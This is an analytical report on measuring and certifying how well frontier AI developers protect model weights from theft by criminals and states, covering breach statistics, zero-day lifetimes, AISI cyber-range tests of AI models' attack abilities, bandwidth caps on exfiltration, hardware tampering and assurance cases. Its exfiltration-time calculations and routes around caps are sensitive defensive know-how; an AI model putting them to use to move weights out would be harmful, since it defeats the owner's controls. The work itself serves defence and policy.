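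A company-wide average can also hide the state of the routers and remote-access devices that, according to Mandiant, espionage groups deliberately target. A developer could have thousands of promptly updated laptops and one neglected router on the network path to its model weights. The developer should therefore report the longest time that any known flaw on that path went unpatched, and the login method of every account that can read the weights.

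## Whether a measurement holds for state attackers and for later years

Nearly all the evidence that links security scores to fewer breaches concerns ordinary crime, and all of it describes past years. An AI developer needs to know how well its defences would work against foreign intelligence services, and against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

### Why most insecure people go unharmed

Most internet users seem to get through each year unharmed, although nearly all of them have a weak password or an outdated program somewhere. This suggests that attackers don't always find the weakest link. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, explain this by the economics of attacking people in bulk. An attacker who tries a method on a million people has to pay for a million attempts, so the method must earn more than it costs on average. His income depends much more on how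 well the whole population defends itself, which they call a "sum-of-effort" defence, than on its most careless member.

In the researchers' model, according to notes on their conference talk at rud.is, an attacker goes ahead only if he expects to gain more than he loses. One of their examples is a bank account that a thief could open if he knew the name of the owner's dog. Suppose that finding a dog's name costs $2 per person, that it opens one account in 1,000 and that the average haul is $500 (all invented figures). An attack on a million people would cost $2 million and bring in $500,000, so the thief wouldn't attempt it, even though he could open a thousand of their accounts.

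A company can deter criminals by being better defended than most, because they can choose an easier target. Suppose a gang expects $30,000 from a company it breaks into, and that breaking in costs $10,000 at a typical company and $40,000 at a well-defended one. The gang will leave the well-defended company alone. But a state that wants one developer's model weights can't get them elsewhere, and if it values them at $1 billion, the extra $30,000 would hardly matter.

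This may partly explain why security ratings predict insurance claims. Criminals scan the internet for easy targets, so a company with a poor rating can be more likely to be chosen and more likely to be breached if attacked. A rating could therefore predict claims well but be a poor guide to how the company would fare against an attacker targeting it alone.

States sometimes have a choice of targets too. If three developers have similar models, a state may settle for the weights that are easiest to steal, though it might also try all three. If it settles for one, having better security than the other two would protect a developer but not the public, because the state would still get a frontier model.

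### What a clean record can show

Public records are a poor guide to what states do, so the lack of any known theft of a developer's weights is weak evidence that they are secure against states. RAND relied on experts' word when it included a few advanced state methods, because the evidence wasn't public. Attacks without public evidence don't appear in breach databases or insurance claims, so a model built from those sources can't account for them.

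Even a complete record would be too short to show that thefts are rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that five comparable developers have each gone three years without a known theft, a total of 15 developer-years. If each developer-year independently carries a chance p of a theft, the chance of no thefts is (1 − p)^15. This equals 5 per cent when p is about 18 per cent, so the record is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a theft rate of up to 18 per cent a year. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent a year would take about 300 developer-years without a theft, or 60 years for the five developers.

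These limits assume that developers notice every theft. If they notice only half, the upper limit doubles to about 36 per cent. If they notice only one in ten, the record can't rule out any theft rate at that confidence level. Even if every developer had suffered a theft every year, there would still be a 21 per cent chance (0.9^15) that nobody had noticed any of the 15 thefts. Recent thefts are especially likely to be missing from the record, since intruders in the espionage cases in Mandiant's latest figures went undetected for a median of 122 days.

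The count of thefts also depends on definitions. RAND lists one leaked model, or arguably two. If one of those leaks counted as a theft from a comparable developer, a single theft in 15 developer-years would raise the upper limit from 18 to about 28 per cent. The calculation also treats every year as alike, but frontier models have become more valuable and attackers more capable, so the absence of thefts in 2023 is weak evidence about 2027.

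### How long secret flaws used to last

Attackers' secret knowledge used to change fairly slowly. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) describes a RAND study published that year as the first public research on flaws still unknown to the public. Federal Times reported that the data covered more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016 and that 40 per cent of them were still secret.

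*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) distinguishes a zero-day's longevity, which is how long it remains undiscovered and undisclosed to the public, from the collision rate, which is the percentage of flaws that someone else independently finds and discloses in a given period. The average zero-day lasted 6.9 years from its private discovery to public disclosure, and the collision rate was about 5.7 per cent a year. A state with a stock of 100 such flaws could therefore expect outsiders to find about six of them within a year.

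About a quarter of the exploits RAND studied lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted a decade or more, according to The Intercept (2017). RAND found no pattern in which ones lasted. Flaws didn't disappear sooner if they were severe or in widely available programs, so an owner couldn't have guessed which products were least likely to contain flaws that had been secret for years.

If these figures were typical, a state that could break into a product in 2010 could probably still do so in 2012. If zero-day lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 6.9 years, which fits RAND's quartiles fairly well, about 75 per cent of zero-days would survive for two years. A measurement of the product's strength against that state would also have stayed roughly right for years, but only the state knew enough to make it.

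Brown, of the security firm Exodus, disputed the 6.9 years. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes him putting the average closer to one year and the maximum at three. With a one-year average and the same distribution, about 14 per cent of zero-days would survive for two years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* adds that the dataset was small and perhaps unusual, and that RAND measured how often flaws became public, not how often a rival intelligence service found the same flaw and kept it secret.

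AI models may have made both estimates out of date. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* warns that attackers and software developers can both use these models to find flaws, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has already found thousands of serious ones. If developers fix those flaws, states will lose some of the flaws they have stockpiled sooner, but a state with a similar model can also replace them more quickly. Building a working exploit took a median of 22 days in RAND's data, whereas attackers now often exploit a flaw before its fix appears.

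### How fast AI models are improving at attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. One of its tests is a set of self-contained tasks that each require a model to find and exploit a weakness. AISI rates each task by how long a human expert would need, which it measured for over a third of the tasks and estimated for the rest. It then calculates the task length at which a model would succeed 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

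In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Over a year, the length would grow 5.9-fold at the newer rate, compared with 2.8-fold at the older one.

Two newer models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't tell by how much, because Mythos Preview completed, on every attempt, all six tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, and the longest task takes only 12 hours. AISI limited the models to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task, which keeps results comparable between models but understates what they can do. AISI stresses that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

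AISI also tests whether models can complete a whole attack on a cyber range, a simulated network. A range called The Last Ones has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI thinks a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

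A month later AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 7 to 65 per cent for three successes and 26 to 88 per cent for six. The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, and this is stronger evidence of improvement.

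A range like The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and an AI model isn't penalized for setting off alerts, so a slow, noisy attack scores as well as a quick, quiet one. These differences from a well-defended network matter a good deal to the timeline models. AISI said it couldn't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It also predicted that undefended ranges would soon become too easy to tell the best models apart.

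### A range meant to last longer

AISI consulted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on a series of harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research. It has stronger safeguards than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a route through it. It took five months to design, build and secure. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

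AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models solved the range in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which lost another run to an infrastructure fault.

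The models had several advantages over a real intruder. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from assisting attacks, and no security team was watching. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, but it didn't give them login credentials. The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

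The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". For the next version, AISI plans to test models that start outside the network separately from models that start inside. This should help a network's owner, because a network might be hard to enter but have weak defences against someone already inside.

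### AI agents as a repeatable yardstick

These tests come close to measuring the probability that a system survives an attack of a given effort, which Littlewood and colleagues proposed as a measure in 1993. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. Every run succeeded, so Zero Energy had about a one-half chance of surviving a $168 attack by that model. The median for GPT-6 Astra was $429. Both figures lie on a ratio scale, and another laboratory with the same model and the same range should get similar results. Human red teams differ more in skill and can seldom repeat an attack often enough to give a reliable probability.

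An AI agent can also provide many more trials than the historical record. If 300 attacks by a model all fail, the chance that the next one succeeds is below about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At $168 each, 300 attacks would cost about $50,000, whereas getting a similar figure from the record of real thefts would take 300 developer-years. But the two figures measure different things, and the result of the attacks would apply only to that model with that budget and starting position, because all 300 would share the model's blind spots.

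A developer can compare two versions of its network by testing both with the same agent. Suppose an agent gets in on eight of 20 runs in 2026. After a year of improvements, the same agent gets in on two of 20, but an agent using the newest model gets in on 12 of 20 (all invented figures). The developer needs both of the later tests, because the old agent's results suggest that the defences have improved, while the new agent's results show that they still aren't strong enough.

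Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, may suit the first purpose best. AISI notes that their providers can't change or withdraw them once people have copies, so a developer could repeat the same test for years.

How hard an AI agent finds a network to attack may not be a good guide to how hard people would find it. A measure that stops the agent might only briefly delay an experienced person. AISI notes that models can fail at tasks a person finishes quickly and succeed at ones that people find difficult. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which reports tests on real software and hardware, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 per cent of the challenges labelled Easy but 17 per cent of those labelled Hard.

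Dollars are also an unstable unit of effort. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. An attacker who switched from Claude to DeepSeek for these tasks would cut his costs by 98 per cent, even though the systems he was attacking hadn't changed. The $168 for Zero Energy also isn't what a criminal would pay, because he can't simply buy GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards.

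### How soon a reading expires

An owner who had tested the Zero Energy network only with GPT-5.6 Sol would have recorded a perfect defence, but the network failed every completed test against GPT-6 Astra. The median cost of breaking in then fell by 61 per cent from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. The network's defences hadn't changed, so this is a much faster version of the decline Mansourzadeh and Somayaji describe, in which a system weakens as attackers learn more.

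Test questions also become less useful over time. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws, but 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Some of the difference may come from what the model learned about older flaws in training. A benchmark can stay useful for longer if it includes much harder problems. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the Easy challenges, up from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the hardest, labelled Elite.

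How quickly a result becomes outdated depends partly on how soon criminals can get a comparable model without safeguards. In July 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2, then the most capable open-weight model it had tested for cyberattacks, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The lower figure comes from self-contained tasks and the higher one from cyber ranges, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it has few of them.

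Suppose a developer's network withstands every model available when it is tested, but a closed model released three months later can break in. If open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, criminals could have an equivalent open-weight model seven to ten months after the test. AISI cautions that the past lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in capability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for open-weight release, performed well below the newest frontier models, though The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2. AISI thinks open-weight models comparable to the Astra models could appear in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

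After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. A single cutoff date doesn't suit every measurement, because some go out of date faster than others. Copying two terabytes through a connection with a fixed speed limit will take as long in 2027 as in 2025, provided the limit still works. A vulnerability scan may be out of date within days. A rating such as SL3 falls in between, because the criminal groups it refers to will become more capable. The NCSC has assessed that AI tools will "highly likely" give more state and non-state attackers the ability to break into systems.

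Even encryption can weaken over time. A sufficiently large quantum computer could perform the calculation whose difficulty keeps Diffie-Hellman key exchange secure, so a thief could record encrypted traffic now and read it years later. In December 2026 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and several other companies urged organisations to adopt NIST's post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to resist such computers, according to ABC Color's *Reino Unido reconoce la urgencia de reforzar la ciberseguridad* (2026). Decryption years later does less harm to the owner of model weights than to someone guarding medical records, since today's leading model may be worth little by then.

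Defenders can use the same AI models, and AISI reports that these models have made significant advances in finding flaws. A developer with early access to a closed model can attack its own network and repair what the model finds before an equivalent open-weight model appears. This helps only if the repairs keep up, which is why Haigh recommends dealing with flaws within hours. The developer should also use a different model, or people, to check the result, because the model that supplied the list of repairs will find less the second time even if other attackers would find as much as before.

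These tests apply less well to the most capable states. The NCSC expects most attackers to rely on ready-made AI models and only "highly capable state actors" to be able to develop their own for attacks, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. A developer can try the ready-made models on its own network before most criminals do, but it can't obtain a state's private model. If a ready-made model breaks in without setting off an alarm, the developer can safely assume that such a state could too. If every ready-made model fails, the state may still have a better model or an insider.

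## Whether any metric could certify a protection level for model weights

Lawmakers will want to know whether a developer's weights are safe, even though no test can rule out theft by a better-equipped state. A level such as SL4 gives them only a rough answer, because its definition includes no numerical probability or time period. A certificate outsiders could rely on would have to be more specific.

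### What an assessor would have to specify

To certify a protection level, an assessor would have to specify the attacker, the asset, the period and the probability that the attacker fails. One participant in an informal online discussion specified roughly these things, defining "state-proof" security as an 80 to 90 per cent probability that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would fail over two years. "Top-priority" meant one of the three cyberattacks the state cared about most that year. The participant thought this roughly matched RAND's SL5.

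The informal definition is much stronger than SL5, which requires only a plausible claim to stop "most" such operations. Stopping 51 per cent would count as "most". A two-year effort may also include many attempts. If it included ten independent ones, each would need about a 98 or 99 per cent chance of failing for the whole effort to fail as often as the informal definition requires.

A developer can't support this claim with a list of controls, because RAND attaches no probability to its lists. A record without thefts wouldn't help much either. Supporting the claim at 95 per cent confidence would take between 27 and 57 developer-years without a theft, and the developers would have to be under top-priority attack the whole time and certain to notice any attack that succeeded. Another participant, who had worked in formal security, doubted that any measures could protect a file in use against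 such an effort for two years.

A certificate would also need to define precisely what is being protected. RAND lists five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, the public service, and copies that another organisation runs on its own premises. A lawmaker could infer little about the other four from a certificate that covered only one. The assessor must also decide how much of the model a thief has to take for it to count as stolen. RAND warns that a copy with only 4 bits per weight can still perform decently. Many models also use only some of their parts for each query, so even a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities.

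A certificate might read as follows (the details are invented): "Until 31 December 2028, an operation by a leading state with a budget of up to $1 billion has at most a 15 per cent chance of obtaining a usable copy of Model M from sites A and B, provided that the nine listed assumptions hold." Nobody can yet derive the 15 per cent from measurements, but an assessor can calculate one part of the claim, which is how long a thief would need to copy the weights over a network.

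### A physical cap on outgoing data

RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for hardware, such as low-bandwidth cables, that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. All outgoing connections together should carry no more than a small share of the weights' size each year. RAND gives 5 per cent as an example but says that setting the threshold accurately needs more research. Thiergart and colleagues include a similar cap in their SL5 draft and also leave the number open.

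The cap slows a thief even if the defenders notice nothing. It also depends less than most defences on what exploits he has. A zero-day might give him full control of a server, but it won't make a slow cable faster. Unlike the holding time of most software, the P in Schwartau's condition, a cap's holding time is something an engineer can calculate:

T = S / (k × r × u)

Here T is the time to copy the weights, S is their stored size, and k is the factor by which the thief can compress them. The cap is r, and u is the share of it the thief can use.

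Suppose, as an illustration, that a model takes up 2 terabytes, the thief compresses it fourfold, the cap is 10 megabytes a second and he can use a tenth of it. He then has to move 500,000 megabytes at 1 megabyte a second, which takes 5.8 days. For the copying to take longer than 122 days, the median dwell time in Mandiant's latest espionage cases, the cap would have to be below about 0.47 megabytes a second. These are the results for the same model under other assumptions:

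| Cap (megabytes a second) | Reduction in size | Share of the cap the thief can use | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | All | 2.3 days |
| 10 | Fourfold | A tenth | 5.8 days |
| 10 | Fourfold | All | 14 hours |
| 0.47 | Fourfold | A tenth | About 122 days |
| 0.0032 (5 per cent of stored size a year) | Fourfold | All | 5 years |
| 0.0032 (5 per cent of stored size a year) | Sixteenfold | All | 15 months |

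The usable share is the hardest of these numbers to justify. A thief may disguise stolen data as ordinary output, so any share below 100 per cent assumes that the company's monitoring works. If the certificate is meant to hold even when monitoring fails, the assessor should assume that the thief can use the whole cap. The cap for 122 days then falls to about 0.047 megabytes a second. Even this would be too high for many cases, since half of those espionage intrusions lasted longer than the 122-day median.

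The reduction in size matters just as much. The last row of the table assumes that the thief keeps 4 bits of each 16-bit weight and takes only a quarter of the weights. A cap of 5 per cent of the stored size then lets out, each year, 80 per cent of what he needs, so he finishes well within the two years of the informal definition. To allow for this, RAND advises developers to assume that the effective size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than their size in memory. A cap of 5 per cent of that smaller size would let out 10 gigabytes a year, and the same thief would need twelve and a half years.

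A low cap also restricts legitimate use. If the average answer to a customer is 2 kilobytes, a cap of 100 gigabytes a year (the 5 per cent in the table) allows about 137,000 answers a day, far too few for a service with millions of daily users. A developer could spread the service over many sites, but the cap would then have to cover all of them together. If 20 sites each had their own 5 per cent allowance, an intruder with access to all of them could copy a different twentieth of the file from each and have the whole file within a year.

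Thiergart and colleagues largely avoid this conflict because their main use case is a company whose AI systems do most of its research and which gets less of its value from serving customers. In their draft, they recommend keeping data-heavy work inside the enclosure that holds the weights, and suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before the answers leave the enclosure. They assume the model is much larger than the outputs the company needs, and call for other controls where it isn't.

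The SL3 benchmark has a milder version for researchers who run their own code on the weights. RAND suggests, for example, limiting each account to 1 gigabyte a month and allowing at most 50 accounts. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need almost 42 years to take out 500 gigabytes, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need only ten months.

The experts whom RAND consulted disagreed sharply about caps. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. The calculation suggests that both could be right about different sites. At a research site with little outgoing traffic, a cap could protect the weights for years, while a busy public service might need a cap so high that a thief could copy them out in hours.

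### What the cap leaves open

The cap does not slow a thief who carries the weights out of the building. The SL5 draft creates some opportunities for this, because it requires staff to use encrypted physical media for any transfer too large for the cap. A thief who stole such a drive would also need the key, so the certificate would depend on how well the company protects both the drives and the keys.

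An attacker could also remove the cap without touching any software, by replacing the device that enforces it. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify an AI chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses all the chip's other security mechanisms. An assessor can measure the cap on the day of an inspection, but has to rely on guards, seals and checks on suppliers for the rest of the year.

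Other copies of the weights may have no cap on how fast they can be copied. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* notes that by November 2025 Anthropic had partnerships with all three major cloud providers and ran its models on several kinds of chip. It concludes that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them. A certificate for one site therefore gives the minimum copying time for that site only, and a thief can target another site instead.

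The cap also gives smaller models less protection. Suppose a 20-gigabyte model had the same dangerous abilities as the 2-terabyte one. Under the cap of 100 gigabytes a year, an attacker could copy out all its weights in 73 days without compressing them. Reducing the cap in proportion, to 1 gigabyte a year, would allow only about 1,400 answers a day. RAND accepts that the approach may stop being workable if much smaller models become dangerous.

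A 1-megabyte document describing how to train a better model would pass through the same cap in about five minutes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that protecting such knowledge from the most capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting of staff and separate supply chains. The cap doesn't prevent distillation either, because the model's answers to customers have to leave the site.

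### Proofs about small components

Formal verification could strengthen some of the assumptions behind a certificate. Engineers describe a component and the property it should have in mathematical language, then use software to prove that the property holds in every state the component can reach. Testing alone can't do this for most components. A component that accepts any 64-bit input has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

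RAND's design for secure inference data centres uses such proofs for the protocols that carry messages between separate parts of the system. The design limits each component to the features it needs, partly because simple components are easier to verify. RAND recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that constraints such as fixed software limit wider use.

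Proving that each part of a system is safe doesn't guarantee that the whole is safe. Thiergart and colleagues describe "composition attacks", in which an attacker combines individually authorised operations to leak data. They say that current chips lack mechanisms to prevent this. Their proposed remedies include firmware that permits only approved sequences of operations, and merging many small operations into larger ones that engineers verify both separately and in combination.

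The proof also has to apply to the program the machine is running. Irregular describes how a chip can provide cryptographic evidence of this, called attestation. An outsider can then check that the running code is the approved code, which doesn't copy or leak the protected data. But this evidence is only as trustworthy as the chip, and Thiergart and colleagues note that makers of commercial chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. A state that can get into the building or the factory could therefore attack the chip that the proof relies on.

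### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

An assessor could combine caps, proofs, tests and audits in an assurance case, a structured argument that engineers use in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The assessor divides one overall claim into smaller claims, attaches evidence to each and lists the assumptions behind the argument.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) applies a related method to an AI data centre facing a state attacker. It starts with the losses the owner wants to prevent and derives the constraints the whole organisation must satisfy. It contrasts this with tactical planning, which starts with threats and technical controls. Starting with the loss helps certification because the assessor has to consider every way it could happen, including those that no control on the list addresses.

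In a simple version of the argument, the assessor sets an upper limit on the chance of each kind of theft and adds the limits together. The chance that at least one theft succeeds can't exceed this total, even if the routes are related. These figures for a two-year period are invented:

| Route | Highest chance of success | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Copying over the network | 2% | Measured cap and inspections of the device that enforces it |
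| Carrying the weights out | 3% | Staged break-ins and records of every drive |
| Stealing another copy | 3% | Regular searches for copies |
| Using tampered hardware | 4% | Checks on suppliers and examination of chips |

The four limits add up to 12 per cent. If the routes the assessor has missed add no more than 3 per cent between them, the total is at most 15 per cent and the invented certificate's claim holds. If they add 10 per cent, the total is 22 per cent and the developer no longer meets even the lower end of the informal definition. The result can therefore depend on the figure for missed routes, for which the assessor has the least evidence.

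The other numbers also differ in reliability. If copying the weights under the cap takes longer than two years, a thief can succeed over the network only by defeating the cap, so the 2 per cent estimate concerns one device that engineers can take apart. The 4 per cent estimate for tampered hardware depends on what foreign intelligence services can do to a supplier. Adding the two figures hides this difference, so the assessor should publish the evidence for each alongside the total.

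An assurance case at least shows where it could fail. If an audit finds an unlisted copy of the weights, readers can see which assumption was wrong and how much of the argument depended on it. A company that had reported only "SL4" could respond to the same finding by adding a control to its list and keeping the label.

### What developers state and who could confirm it

In 2025 the leading developers described their protection in different terms. Anthropic named a class of attacker, promising models "highly protected" against non-state thieves, while Google DeepMind used RAND's scale. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reports that DeepMind, in version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, planned only SL2 even for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. It also reports that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures or benchmarks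 for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

Companies revise these policies often, so the 2025 wording is a poor guide to current protection, but it does show how hard the statements were to compare. An outsider could place DeepMind's target on RAND's scale but would have had to guess where "highly protected" belonged. Setting a target also doesn't show that a system has reached it, and RAND's 2024 benchmarks included no process for an outsider to verify that.

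Developers have also helped to write technical requirements. A paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic explains what hardware and software must guarantee for models to run without exposing their weights. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, though Thiergart and colleagues say this doesn't imply endorsement of everything in it. Neither document is evidence that either company's current systems meet the requirements.

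The SL5 draft would let a company's own chief security officer or site manager accredit its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The experience of defence contractors who scored themselves is a reason to doubt that it does.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares several alternatives, drawing on a study of seven American compliance schemes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Under the strictest, a new law would require developers of high-risk models to follow security standards, and the government would inspect their sites and test their security by trying to break in. A second would authorise developers to supply federal agencies. Under a third, an industry body would certify members that passed an outside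 audit and could withdraw the certificate later.

Mitch and colleagues expect the government scheme to provide the most security and burden companies the most. They think an industry scheme might have weaker requirements, because companies could decline to join a strict one. But its members might more willingly follow rules they had helped to write, and their engineers know which requirements are practical. These are informed judgements, since none of the schemes exists yet for frontier AI.

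Government testers could also test SL4 or SL5 more realistically than a private assessor could. Nevo proposes that American intelligence and military agencies attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical intrusion and employees' credentials. However, the agencies might hold back their best tools, because each use risks exposing them and Nevo also wants developers to fix critical weaknesses quickly. A developer could therefore pass without facing the methods that a rival state would use.

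Official standards for these facilities are still at an early stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft published in July for public comment, analyses threats and gaps in protection and gives basic recommendations. NIST also scheduled talks on the SL5 draft and RAND's SL3 standard at a workshop that month (NIST, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026) examines gaps in existing standards and lists states and sophisticated insiders among the threats.

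### Whether a conditional certificate is worth having

Governments and customers have to decide whether to trust developers even if nobody issues certificates. A certificate that states its assumptions would give them more to question than a bare assurance. If it assumes that no other copies of the weights exist, a lawmaker who might not have known that copies matter can ask who last searched for them and what they found.

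A shared certificate could also change companies' incentives. Nevo argues that developers bear only part of the harm from a theft, and that a company that spends heavily on security when its competitors don't may fall behind them. If every developer needed the same certificate before offering a certain kind of model, a careful company would lose less ground to competitors by paying for a low cap or a second set of guards.

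The main danger is that people will remember the level and forget the conditions. "Copying the weights from site A over the network takes at least 15 months" could easily become "the weights are safe for 15 months", although a thief with a stolen drive might need only an afternoon. The participant who had worked in formal security described a related problem, in which clients would ask for a high level of assurance, refuse the measures it required, and then usually adopt something much weaker and treat it as equivalent.

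A mistaken certificate could be worse than none if it leads a developer to take more risk. A company unsure of its security might keep its most dangerous model on an isolated network, but put it on a dozen public sites once certified. If the certificate turned out to be wrong and the weights were stolen, nobody could recall them.

These objections apply much more strongly to some certificates than to others. An inspector can measure a bandwidth cap, examine the device that enforces it and calculate how long copying the weights would take, so a certificate of the copying time would rest on good evidence whichever state was attacking. The claim that a leading state has an 85 per cent chance of failing rests mostly on judgement, and a certificate would make it look more exact than it is. An issuer could certify the copying time now and publish the overall probability separately as an expert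 estimate, with a range.

The certificate should also lapse as soon as the developer opens another site, replaces the hardware that enforces the cap or builds a much smaller model with similar abilities. Any of these changes could make the copying time wrong long before the expiry date.
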